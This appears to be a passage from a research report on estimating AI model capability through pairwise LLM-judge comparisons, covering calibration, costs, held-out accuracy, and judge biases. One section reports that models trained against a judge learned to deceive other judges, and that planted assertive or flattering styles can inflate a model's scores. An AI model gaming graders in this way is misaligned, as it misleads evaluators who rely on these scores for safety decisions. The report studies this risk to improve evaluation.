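The evaluator therefore needs a calibrated scale to compare a model with a safety threshold, to track progress between groups of models that were never compared with each other, or to predict performance on harder tasks. In the example, the item response formula gives the target a 49% chance of solving an item with difficulty 2, discrimination 1.5 and no guessing floor. The ends of the target's predictive interval correspond to chances of 15% and 83%. An estimate this uncertain would be little use for a safety decision, even though the target clearly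 ranks first in the verdicts.

A ranking needs error bars too, because nine models make 36 pairs and some differences will look significant by chance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes how to widen the intervals for the pairwise differences until all of them are likely to be correct at once, which gives each model a range of possible ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) applies a similar correction to human votes from Chatbot Arena. The resulting ranges matched the published ones for about half the models and were wider for the rest.

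### Adding a term for style or length

If the judge prefers long or heavily formatted solutions, the evaluator can try to separate that preference from capability by adding a term to the model:

log odds that model i beats model j = k(θᵢ − θⱼ) + w × x

Here x is the difference in style between the two transcripts, such as how many times longer one is than the other, and w is the strength of the judge's preference. Remeli and Hardt used answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, plus a term for whether the answer came from the judge's own model family. They estimated these preferences together with the models' strengths, and the corrections changed the rankings only slightly.

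To apply this to a calibrated scale, the evaluator fits k and w to the individual verdicts on reference pairs, then subtracts the style effect from the target's log odds. Suppose each doubling of transcript length adds 0.3 to a model's log odds, and the target's transcripts are twice as long as C's. The correction lowers the target's log odds against C from 0.50 to 0.20. If k stays at 0.93, the estimate from that comparison falls from 2.13 to 1.81.

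This correction can also remove real evidence, because stronger models may write longer solutions when they check their work. If the strongest references always write the most, length can't be distinguished from capability in the data. The most useful verdicts are on items where the weaker model wrote more. With eight references there may be few of these, so it makes sense to keep a style term only if it lowers the leave-one-out error, and to report the estimate with and without it.

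### What the comparisons cost

Eight references form 28 pairs, and comparing eight targets with each reference adds 64. Judging all 92 pairs on 100 items in both orders takes up to 18,400 verdicts. Testing two more candidate judges on the reference pairs takes up to 11,200 more.

Pairwise judging cost Hamada and colleagues $55 to $105 per period, compared with $2 to $7 for absolute scoring. Absolute scoring needs only 1,600 ratings for the same 16 models, and each rating covers one transcript instead of two. The pairwise judge therefore reads about 23 times as much text, so one would expect a cost gap of about this size.

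An evaluator who tests models one at a time can reuse the verdicts on reference pairs. There are up to 5,600 of these, and each new target needs at most 1,600 more. The total number of verdicts therefore grows linearly with the number of targets, because the procedure never compares targets with each other.

The budget is best spent on comparisons with reference models close to the target in capability, because a verdict is most informative when the two models are about equally likely to win. In the example, the target wins 62.5% of its comparisons with C and 87.5% of those with A, so each comparison with C provides about twice as much information as one with A.

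Some benchmarks save money by comparing every model with a single fixed opponent, called an anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show that a badly matched anchor can waste many of these comparisons. Of the 22 models they tested as anchors, OpenAI's o3 was the strongest and gave the least accurate ranking. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so the verdicts on those prompts didn't distinguish the other models from one another.

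Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend an anchor of middling ability for ranking a wide range of models. For a new model near the top, the references closest in ability are the strongest ones. This may help explain why Hamada and colleagues found that removing strong references did more damage than removing weak ones.

### Why more items stop helping

In coding and cybersecurity, $6 of comparisons on only a tenth of the items beat the baseline. When Hamada and colleagues used all the items, the estimates generally improved, but in some rounds the extra verdicts made little difference.

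Separating models that are close together takes many verdicts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate how many verdicts a simple one-sided test needs for an 80% chance of detecting which model is better. The last column converts their win rates to capability using the example's k.

| Stronger model's true win rate | Verdicts needed | Difference in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 153 | 0.44 |
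| 70% | 37 | 0.91 |

The test assumes independent verdicts, so judging the same pair in both orders provides less evidence than two independent verdicts would. With 100 items, an evaluator probably can't distinguish a target from a single reference 0.2 units away.

Adding items reduces only the error that comes from the choice of items. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this distinction for benchmarks scored by a language model, where the judge's own error remains however many items there are. Suppose a judge's bias shifts an estimate by 0.4 units, and the random error is 0.4 with 25 items, 0.2 with 100 and 0.1 with 400. The typical total error is then 0.57, 0.45 and 0.41, so quadrupling the number of items from 100 to 400 reduces it by less than a tenth.

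Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena data contained the right value less often as the sample grew. The intervals narrowed, but they left out error from the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt.

A constant bias explains why the error stops falling, but not why it rose with more items in the early-2026 maths round. Shrinkage probably explains the rise. With few items, the reference pairs scatter widely around the line, so the verdicts get little weight and the estimate stays near the reference mean. As items are added, the scatter falls and the estimate moves towards the value the verdicts imply. If the judge is biased enough, that value can be further from the truth than the reference mean.

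For example, suppose a target's true capability is 1.5, the reference mean is 1.0 and a biased judge's verdicts give an estimate of 0.7. If the verdicts have 30% of the weight and the reference mean has the rest, the combined estimate is 0.91. If the verdicts have 90%, it is 0.73, which is further from the true value. The results for that maths round fit this pattern, with a squared error of 0.41 for the baseline and 0.57 for pairwise judging with all the items.

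An evaluator can check for this problem by calculating the leave-one-out error with 25, 50 and 100 items. If the error has levelled off, the money is better spent on another reference close to the target or on a judge from a different developer. If the error rises, the evaluator should question the judge's reliability before buying more verdicts.

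## Whether the estimates track held-out performance

The leave-one-out test measures how well a judge places models from the reference period. To find out whether the judge can also place newer models, Hamada and colleagues estimated the capabilities of 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, in all four domains. They compared these estimates with the targets' measured capability on the held-out items.

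### Pairwise judging against the alternatives

Averaged over the domains, pairwise judging had a squared error of 0.26 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.34), compared with 1.37 (0.88 to 1.87) for the baseline. This 5.3-fold reduction lowers the typical error from about 1.2 units of θ to about 0.5.

Hamada and colleagues also tried three cheaper methods on the same transcripts. The text-feature method uses a program to measure 13 simple properties of each transcript, such as its length, the number of tool calls and how often the model hedges or corrects itself. The embedding method uses a separate model to turn each transcript into a long list of numbers that represents its content. Both methods average these values for each model and use a regression on the reference models to relate the averages to capability. The third method, absolute scoring, uses a straight line to relate a model's average rating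 to its capability.

The overall errors were 0.86 (0.52 to 1.21) for text features, 1.01 (0.61 to 1.41) for embeddings and 1.01 (0.67 to 1.35) for absolute scoring. Pairwise judging had the lowest error in every domain:

| Method | Science | Maths | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| Text features | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| Embeddings | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 |
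| Absolute scoring | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The main significance test uses each method's gain in log score over the baseline (the log-likelihood ratio), which also depends on how confident the predictions are. Pairwise judging gained 0.68 on average (p = 0.005), so it typically assigned about twice the baseline's probability density to the correct value. The standard error was 0.21, so the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

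None of the other methods improved significantly on the baseline in this test. Embeddings averaged 0.04, absolute scoring −0.21 and text features −0.26, even though all three had lower squared errors than the baseline. This can happen when a method is overconfident. Suppose a method misses a target by 0.9 after typically missing the references by 0.3, while the baseline misses the target by 1.2 after typically missing the references by 0.8. With eight references, the method's density at the right value is 0.05 and the baseline's is 0.16, so the log-likelihood ratio is −1.2 even though the method came closer.

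The interval of 0.18 to 0.34 is probably too narrow. All eight targets in a round share the same references, judge and items, so one bias can shift all their estimates together. The interval also reflects only the variation among models from two periods, and the results in other periods were much worse.

### Why the domains differ

About 70% of the total reduction in error comes from coding and cybersecurity. The average log-likelihood ratio was 1.28 in coding (p < 0.001) and 0.94 in cybersecurity (p = 0.001), so the density at the right value was about 3.6 and 2.6 times the baseline's. The improvement was not significant in science or maths. The overall average was 0.68, so those two domains must average about 0.25, or 1.3 times the baseline's density.

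Embeddings improved significantly in science, although their error there was nearly twice that of pairwise judging. The significance test depends on how consistent the gains are as well as their size, so small gains on most targets can be significant when larger but less consistent gains are not.

Hamada and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to the errors of all the methods in all four domains. In this model, the error of pairwise judging was 0.42 times the baseline's (0.20 to 0.93), a 2.4-fold reduction instead of 5.3-fold. By domain, the ratio was 0.21 in coding, 0.27 in cybersecurity, 0.53 in science and 0.73 in maths, and the intervals for science and maths include 1. The overall gain is probably smaller because the model compares errors proportionally, whereas a few targets with very large baseline errors can dominate a plain average. The model's prior assumptions also pull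 the ratios towards 1.

The method may work better in coding and cybersecurity because the models act as agents and leave a long record of decisions, or because of something about the subjects. Hamada and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations, since all their coding and cybersecurity tasks are agentic and none of their science and maths tasks are. Testing the judge on short written coding problems would help separate them.

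### Results from earlier periods

Science and maths have enough history for five rounds each. In four of the ten, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline:

| Targets from | Science: baseline | Science: pairwise | Maths: baseline | Maths: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.65 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Early 2025 | 1.16 | 0.65 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
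| Late 2025 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Early 2026 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

In the two rounds where the errors are equal, the 95% intervals are also almost identical. The judge's verdicts probably had so little weight that shrinkage left nearly every estimate at the reference mean. In the other two failures, both in maths, the verdicts made the estimates worse. The larger failure came in early 2025, when the targets first included reasoning models.

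If all 14 rounds count equally, including the four in coding and cybersecurity, the average error is 1.42 for the baseline and 0.65 for pairwise judging, a 2.2-fold reduction. An evaluator who expects another change as large as the arrival of reasoning models should rely on this figure more than on the headline one.

Pairwise judging had the lowest error of the five methods in nine of the 14 rounds. Absolute scoring had the lowest in three, including science and maths in early 2026, where its error was 0.20 in both. It also costs far less, so it is a reasonable second method for those domains. But it is less stable, with an error of 4.14 in early-2025 science, compared with 0.65 for pairwise judging.

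The text-feature method did even worse in early 2025, with a squared error of 38 in science and 578 in maths. The maths error means a typical miss of 24 units, far more than the gap between the best and worst models. A regression fitted to eight older models can give absurd results when a new model's reasoning is much longer than any in the references.

Part of the difference between pairwise judging and absolute scoring may come from how each method converts judgments into estimates. Pairwise judging shrinks uncertain estimates towards the reference mean, while absolute scoring extrapolates along a straight line, however extreme the ratings are. Applying the same shrinkage to absolute scoring would show how much of pairwise judging's advantage comes from comparing transcripts directly.

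*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) offers some independent support for direct comparison. When language models judged how hard medical exam questions were, pairwise comparisons gave a stronger signal of difficulty than absolute ratings, although both methods ranked the judge models in much the same order. This evidence is only suggestive, because judging the difficulty of a question is quite different from judging a model's capability.

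### Using one domain to predict another

Hamada and colleagues next used verdicts from one domain to predict capability in another. They kept the same verdicts but recalculated the judge's sensitivity using the reference models' capabilities in the new domain.

Agentic transcripts predicted capability in other domains well. Coding transcripts predicted cybersecurity capability with an error of 0.33, compared with 0.26 from cybersecurity transcripts and 1.39 for the baseline. Cybersecurity transcripts predicted coding capability with an error of 0.35, against a baseline of 2.14. Both also predicted science and maths capability about as well as transcripts from those domains, with errors between 0.08 and 0.31.

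Transfer in the opposite direction was not significantly better than the baseline in any case. Maths transcripts predicted coding capability with an error of 2.52, worse than the baseline, and science transcripts had an error of 1.59. For cybersecurity, the errors were 1.16 with maths transcripts and 0.94 with science transcripts.

Agentic transcripts may contain more evidence of general ability, but some of the asymmetry could also come from how widely the models differ in each domain. DeepSeek-v3.2 and a thinking version of Qwen3-235B have similar capabilities in science, at 1.13 and 0.98, but in coding they are at 0.95 and −0.80. A judge that read only their science solutions would have little reason to place them so far apart in coding. Predicting science from coding leaves less room for large errors, because the early-2026 targets all lie between 1.22 and 1.76 in science.

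Coding transcripts look like a reasonable substitute when an evaluator has few usable cybersecurity transcripts, perhaps because the judge refuses to read them. But the transfer may succeed because the judge mostly detects general ability, in which case it could miss a model that is unusually good at cybersecurity for its overall level. A safety evaluator would especially want to find such a model.

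### A stronger baseline

The baseline assumes that new models are no better on average than those from the previous period, which few evaluators would expect. Using their own scale, Ho and colleagues find that the leading models improve by about 0.6 units a year, and they extend the trend to forecast future capabilities. An evaluator could similarly add the usual improvement to the references' average without reading any transcripts.

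The capabilities Hamada and colleagues list for each model allow a rough check. In science, the average rose from −1.77 for the 2023 models to 0.40 for those from early 2025, or 0.72 per period. Adding 0.72 to the early-2025 average gives a forecast of 1.13 for every late-2025 model. Their actual average was 1.02, and the forecast's squared error is 0.19, close to the judge's 0.17.

The table repeats this for the other recent rounds. It also shows the error from using the targets' true average, which wouldn't be known in advance, as the estimate for every target. Dashes mark rounds with only one earlier period, which isn't enough to calculate a trend.

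| Round | Baseline | Trend forecast | True average of the targets | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, late 2025 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Science, early 2026 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Maths, late 2025 | 2.23 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Coding, late 2025 | 2.65 | – | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Coding, early 2026 | 1.64 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cybersecurity, late 2025 | 1.08 | – | 0.12 | 0.32 |
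| Cybersecurity, early 2026 | 1.70 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Over the five rounds with a forecast, its average error is 0.17, compared with 0.20 for pairwise judging and 1.37 for the baseline.

This comparison favours the forecast. The listed capabilities come from all the items in a domain, while the errors for the baseline and for pairwise judging come from the held-out items, where the gaps between models are larger. The baseline's errors on the held-out items are 1.3 to 2.0 times what the listed capabilities imply. Multiplying the forecast's errors by the same factors raises their average to 0.27, which is somewhat higher than the judge's but still about a fifth of the baseline's.

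The forecast does badly when the pace of progress changes. When progress slowed in late 2024, a forecast based on the one earlier rise would have had an error of 0.93 in science and 1.10 in maths, compared with 0.54 and 0.11 for the judge. In early 2025, progress in maths sped up, and the judge's error of 3.97 was larger than the forecast's, which would have been about 0.7, or 1.1 after the same adjustment.

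Much of the 5.3-fold improvement over the baseline therefore seems to come from recognizing that the new generation is stronger, which an evaluator could often have guessed. The judge is worth using mainly if it can show whether a particular new model is ahead of or behind its generation, because a trend can't show this.

### Telling apart models of the same generation

An evaluator usually wants to compare a new model with others released around the same time. Hamada and colleagues do not report a rank correlation between estimated and measured capability for models from the same period, so the evidence that the estimates rank such models correctly is indirect.

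The column for the true average gives a rough test of the judge. It shows the mean squared error from assigning every target the group's average capability, which is the variance of their capabilities. In coding in early 2026, this and the judge's error were both 0.11, so the judge's low error doesn't show that it could tell those eight models apart.

In late-2025 coding, the judge's error was 0.17. Giving every model the average target would have produced an error of 0.62, the variance of the targets. The estimates must therefore have followed the differences between the targets, since an error as low as 0.17 requires a correlation of at least 0.85. But the models were easy to separate, because five of the targets were between 0.53 and 1.12 and the other three were between −0.90 and −0.30. A judge that put every model in the right group and gave it the group's average would have had an error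 of only 0.06.

The judge did worse than the true average would have in both cybersecurity rounds, in early-2026 science and in early-2026 maths. For maths, this follows because even the baseline beat the judge, and the true average has the lowest squared error of any single value given to every target.

These comparisons again mix the listed capabilities with errors measured on the held-out items. After adjustment, the judge is ahead in late-2025 science and maths and in both coding rounds, but still behind in cybersecurity and in the early-2026 science and maths rounds.

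The order can be right even when the error is larger than the variance. If the judge had placed every early-2026 science target exactly half a unit too low, its error would be the same 0.25 that was observed, but the ranking would be perfect. Paul argues in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* that a ranking and a claim about the level of capability need different evidence. He cites the move from SWE-bench Verified to the harder SWE-bench Pro, where scores fell from 93.9% to 77.8% but the ranking stayed the same. Calculating the rank correlation within each period from the existing estimates would show whether the errors in pairwise judging also leave the ranking intact.

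*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study of customer-service agents, gives some reason for doubt. It compared 25 agent configurations, built from 14 models, on simulated conversations with shoppers and airline passengers. A judge scored each conversation separately, and ranking the agents by average score gave almost the same order as ranking them by success rate (rank correlation 0.94).

The judge was much less reliable on close pairs. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it preferred the less successful one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs that were far apart. Among the 11 best agents, the rank correlation was between 0.25 and 0.51, depending on the judge, and was never statistically significant. Close pairs made up 55% of all pairs among the better half of agents.

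Some of those errors must come from noise in the success rates, because 10 points is close to the smallest difference the tasks could detect. The 95% interval for the 31% is also wide, from 12% to 50%. Averaging four judges gave the same error rate on close pairs as using the best single judge. Leaving a pair unranked when the gap in scores was within the noise halved the error rate to 15% on the remaining pairs.

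Bodhwani and colleagues studied ratings of single conversations, many of which had failed. Pairwise judging might do better on close pairs, or it might do worse when every transcript is correct. Their results still show that a high correlation across a wide range of models is weak evidence that a method ranks the strongest few correctly. An evaluator using pairwise judging can decline to rank two targets when the gap between them is small compared with the leave-one-out error.

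### Comparing answers that are both right or both wrong

Remeli and Hardt compared a judge's rankings with accuracy rankings on five benchmarks, which helps show whether judges can find a difference between models when correctness doesn't provide one. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so the models had to write out their answers. The judge saw two answers to a question, but not the reference answer, and chose whichever of the two it was more confident was correct.

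With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the Bradley–Terry rankings put about 10% of model pairs in the wrong order (an average τ of about 0.80). In almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. When Remeli and Hardt kept only those comparisons, τ fell to 0.68, so about 16% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The more accurate model still tended to win these comparisons.

The judge didn't need to be good at a task to rank models on it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b answers only 4.9% correctly. Its pairwise verdicts put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% when it marked each answer as right or wrong. But Gemma-3-27B ranked the models much better by marking answers one at a time, because the few it marked wrong happened to come mostly from the weakest models.

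Repetition was one cause of the preference between equally correct answers. Some models fail to stop after their final answer and repeat it, or invent new questions and answer those. Remeli and Hardt tested whether this changes verdicts, using pairs from BIG-Bench Hard in which neither answer had this fault and both were right or both wrong. OpenAI's o3 preferred answer A in 65% of the original pairs. When they added three more copies of the question and answer to the end of A, this fell to 29%. When they did the same to B instead, it rose to 81%. Their conference slides report a fall from 81% to 29%, which compares the two altered versions with each other.

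When only one answer was correct, the repetition made no significant difference. The judge seems to have used repetition mainly when correctness didn't distinguish the answers, as in a pair of solved transcripts.

The cue was useful here because models that repeat themselves tend to be less accurate. The fault appeared in 65% of all answers to BIG-Bench Hard, including 98% of those from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and none of GPT-4o's. In nearly half of the comparisons between equally correct answers, exactly one answer had the fault. The cue is unlikely to help with recent leading models, which rarely fail to stop. A judge comparing those models would need to find other differences, which might not track capability as well.

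The study is weaker evidence for pairwise judging after saturation than its correlations suggest. It compares the ranking with accuracy on the same benchmark, not on harder tasks. The comparisons behind the τ of 0.68 include pairs of wrong answers, in which one answer may be closer to the truth. Most of the benchmarks were not saturated, and the models ranged from tiny ones to Claude Opus 4, so they were easier to rank than models of similar ability. Remeli and Hardt also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, though restoring them on the benchmark where their removal mattered most lowered τ only from 0.85 to 0.82.

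Coding agents are a counterexample. Sahoo and colleagues' score for the quality of a coding run separates passing runs from failing ones fairly well. A randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one about 77% of the time. But when they averaged a similar score over only the passing runs, the resulting ranking of the eight models had a correlation of just 0.24 with the ranking by success rate. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, was third by success rate and sixth by quality.

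With eight models, a correlation of 0.24 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. The score also comes from fixed rules instead of a judge's verdicts. Pairwise judging had its lowest error in coding, so the judge probably relied on more than an orderly sequence of exploring, editing and testing.

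## How the ranking goes wrong and how to tell

Pairwise judging failed most clearly in early 2025, with the first reasoning models. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and often doubt an approach, drop it and try another. In the maths round for that period, five of the eight targets were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528. The references and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B from late 2024, were all non-reasoning models.

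Hamada and colleagues found that the estimates for the five reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. For comparison, the strongest and weakest references are 1.8 units apart when all the maths items count. The squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for the other three targets.

The baseline, which ignores the transcripts, did better than the judge on the five reasoning models. Its error over all eight targets was 3.41, so its error on those five was at most 5.5, even if it was exactly right about the other three. The judge's estimates for the reasoning models were all too low, so it can only have done worse than the baseline by placing at least one of them below the average reference. If it had only failed to notice the improvement, it would have left them near the average.

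When Hamada and colleagues removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the error fell to 3.37, still a typical miss of 1.8 units. The drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), but with only five models the test could easily have missed a real effect. Based on the models' listed capabilities, the baseline's error on these five was about 5. The judge therefore probably did better than the baseline with the reasoning removed, but worse with it included.

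### Why the judge may have underrated them

The judge may have mistaken visible doubt for weakness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every judge tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. If this bias was the main cause, hiding the reasoning should have removed most of the error, but it removed only about half.

Visible reasoning can count for or against a model, depending on the judge. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges to mark answers with and without the reasoning behind them. On one set of factual questions, only 23% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of all the answers without the reasoning and 88% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43% without it and 19% with it. Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant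 facts into the reasoning to make it less fluent, and nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. Reasoning that keeps changing direction may look similarly disjointed.

Unfamiliar writing could also have been the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that judges prefer text that is predictable to them. Reasoning models' writing would be unfamiliar to a judge that predates them, so a newer judge should do much better with the same references. The next maths round fits this explanation, since its judge was a reasoning model and the error was only 0.27. But its references also included reasoning models, so the low error may not be due to the judge.

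A newer judge might have a different weakness. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that phrases imitating reflection, such as "wait, let me think", can sway judges that are reasoning models.

Finally, the new training may have improved the models mainly on hard problems and left their solutions to easy ones much the same. In that case a newer judge wouldn't help, but harder saturated items might. Such uneven improvement could explain why the error stayed high without the reasoning, but not why the judge placed a reasoning model below the average reference.

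In science, the same eight targets had an error of 0.65, well below the baseline's 1.16, which complicates all these explanations. The judge in science was a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, and the targets' average lead over the references was smaller (0.9 units, compared with 1.4 in maths). Rerunning the maths round with a 2026 judge and the original references would show how much of the failure came from the judge. Removing the hesitation from the reasoning would test whether it was the problem.

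The leave-one-out test could not have revealed this fault in early 2025. The one hint was that averaging the three candidate judges lowered the error, so their judgments of the targets must have differed.

### How irrelevant features mislead a judge

A judge has to infer a model's capability from features of the text that usually go with it, such as a full derivation or tidy code, but these can be present without it. In the quantum mechanics example, the judge rewarded a derivation and missed the error in it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the same problem with code, where judges give too much credit for clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to faults that only matter when the program runs.

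Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, planted such features on purpose. They recorded which of two chatbot responses the judge preferred, then had a language model rewrite the losing response in a more assertive, more complex or more flattering style, with instructions not to change any factual claims, even wrong ones. The judge's preference switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases, compared with only 9% when the judge scored each response separately.

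The four judges came from the Llama and Qwen families, and the larger ones were no more resistant overall. The highest rate in the study, 42.5%, was for Llama 3.3 70B when the losing response became more assertive. The same model was the judge in the failed maths round. A judge that rewards confidence so readily might well mark down a model that keeps questioning itself.

Tripathi and colleagues also compared responses that followed their instructions equally well and differed only in style. The judges could declare a tie, but they did so in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons. Absolute scoring gave the two responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. In another test, rewriting the responses of the three lowest-ranked chatbots in a more assertive style moved those chatbots well up a pairwise leaderboard but changed the ranking from absolute scores less.

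### Why pairwise judging can still be more accurate

These results seem to contradict Hamada and colleagues, who found pairwise judging more accurate than absolute scoring. Both findings can be true, because direct comparison gives small differences more weight, whatever their cause. That makes the judgment more accurate when the differences come from capability, but less accurate when someone has planted them.

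Suppose a target and a reference are equally capable and each wins half the verdicts. The developer then changes the target's style, and 35% of the target's losses become wins. Its win rate rises to 67.5% and its log odds from 0 to 0.73. With the sensitivity of 0.93 from the earlier worked example, its estimated capability rises by 0.79 units, although it can't do anything new.

Nobody is known to have planted features in the transcripts that Hamada and colleagues used. Some style differences would have varied from item to item and averaged out, and in most rounds the rest seem to have correlated with capability. A planted feature would not average out, because it pushes every verdict in the same direction.

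Absolute scoring isn't necessarily safer once the evaluator converts the ratings into capability estimates. If average ratings rise by only 0.2 points per unit of capability, an assertive style that adds 0.1 points raises the estimate by half a unit. Tripathi and colleagues measured how often preferences changed, which doesn't show how large the error would be after this conversion.

Absolute scoring also has order effects. When a prompt describes what each score means, the judge may favour scores at certain places in the list. Xu and colleagues found that reordering the list changed which response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. An evaluator who suspects that style is driving the verdicts can run both pairwise comparison and absolute scoring. If the two disagree by a full unit, neither estimate is safe to use until the evaluator knows why.

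### Training models to please judges

Developers already use language models as judges during training, especially for tasks with no answer key. A model trained this way could learn to write what judges like without becoming more capable. Researchers have not yet tested how this affects capability estimates from solved transcripts, but related experiments give reason for concern.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which two small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with rewards from different graders. The graders' knowledge barely carried over to new questions, where it corrected about one answer in a hundred. Their preferences about form did carry over, and a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs.

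Some longer answers were also more accurate. When one judge's rewards led a Llama model to answer in full sentences, a third of its previously wrong answers on one benchmark became correct. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a change in style leaves capability unchanged.

Switching to another judge may not solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against one judge and found that some learned to win high scores from other judges by deceiving them. A panel may not help either, because judges often make the same errors. In 76% to 88% of cases where one of Yue and Vance's judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it.

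Using only solved transcripts gives some protection against tricks that appeal to judges, since any transcript that leaves the task unsolved is excluded. But a model can still solve an easy task and then present the solution in the way judges prefer. This risk will grow if developers start to care about their place in such rankings.

### Training that changes how much models write

Training can also change the length of a model's reasoning without a matching change in capability. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that cut reasoning length by 64.3% on average while accuracy rose by 5.7%. A judge that favours long solutions would mark such a model down.

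In the earlier length-preference example, each doubling of length added 0.3 to a model's log odds. A 64.3% cut in length is about one and a half halvings, so it would lower the log odds by 0.45 and the estimate by 0.48 units. That drop is about as large as the method's typical error in recent rounds, and it would make a slightly better model look worse.

Leading models already show the trend towards shorter reasoning. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, the research group Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. To score about 27%, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Length can also vary between models at any one time. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found up to a fivefold difference between models with similar accuracy on the same problems.

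But shorter reasoning can also mean a weaker model. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports that when a small Llama model was penalised for length, its average answer to school maths problems shrank from 78 tokens to 29 and its accuracy fell from 54% to 36%. Rewarding length isn't reliable either. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), small Qwen models trained to reason for longer did so, but the later increases in length tended to come with more repetition.

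Recent judges may be less influenced by length than older ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between length and verdicts for any of their 21 judges, but they used a single prompt and one set of chatbot answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a judge that didn't reason first was noticeably less consistent when answers differed in length.

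Researchers have not tested how the length of solved transcripts affects the capability estimates based on them. An evaluator could test this by running one reference model twice, once normally and once with an instruction to be brief. If the model's success on harder items stays the same but its estimated capability changes, the judge is responding to length.

### Warning signs

The table lists signs that a ranking may be unreliable.

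| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's sensitivity (k) is zero or negative | The judge can't tell the references apart, or it prefers the weaker ones | Drop the benchmark and measure k with another candidate judge |
| The leave-one-out error is no better than the mean's | The verdicts carry little information about capability | Try another judge or longer tasks |
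| Verdicts flip when the order changes | Position bias, or solutions that are nearly the same | Compare flip rates for reference pairs that are close and far apart in capability |
| The error grows with more items | A consistent bias in the judge | Repeat the leave-one-out test with 25, 50 and 100 items, then try a judge from another developer |
| Verdicts follow length | The judge treats length as evidence of capability | Look at reference pairs in which the weaker model wrote more |
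| The developer trained the target in a new way | The link between style and capability has changed | Hide the reasoning, add a reference of the same kind and test the target on harder items |
| The transcripts are very short | There is too little evidence in each solution | Check k for that benchmark, and use agentic tasks if possible |
| The candidate judges disagree about the target | At least one judge is misreading its style | Read the explanations and test the target on harder items |

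The evaluator compares the judge's leave-one-out error with the error from predicting each reference's capability as the average of the others. In the worked example, the references had capabilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, so the averages would predict 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, with a typical error of 0.98. The judge's typical error was 0.26, so its verdicts were clearly useful. If its error had been close to 0.98, the evaluator would have had no reason to trust them.

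To check whether the judge favors longer transcripts, the evaluator can split its verdicts on reference pairs by which model wrote more. If the judge picks the stronger model 80% of the time when that model wrote more, but only 45% of the time when it wrote less, most of the judge's apparent skill comes from favoring longer transcripts.

### Testing the target on a few harder items

If the evaluator can run the target on a few harder items, the results will reveal a very large error that checks on the references miss. Suppose the evaluator chooses ten items whose difficulty equals the target's estimated capability, with a discrimination of 1.5 and no guessing floor. If the estimate is right, the target should solve about five. If its true capability is 2.5 units higher, as with the early reasoning models, it has a 98% chance of solving each item and will probably solve all ten. A correctly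 rated model would solve nine or more only about 1% of the time.

Suitable items should be easy to find when the judge has underrated a model, because the estimate then tends to fall within the range of the references, and the evaluator already has items at that level from measuring them. But ten items are far too few to catch a small error. A model rated half a unit too low would solve about seven of them, and a correctly rated model could easily do the same by chance.

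### What to report

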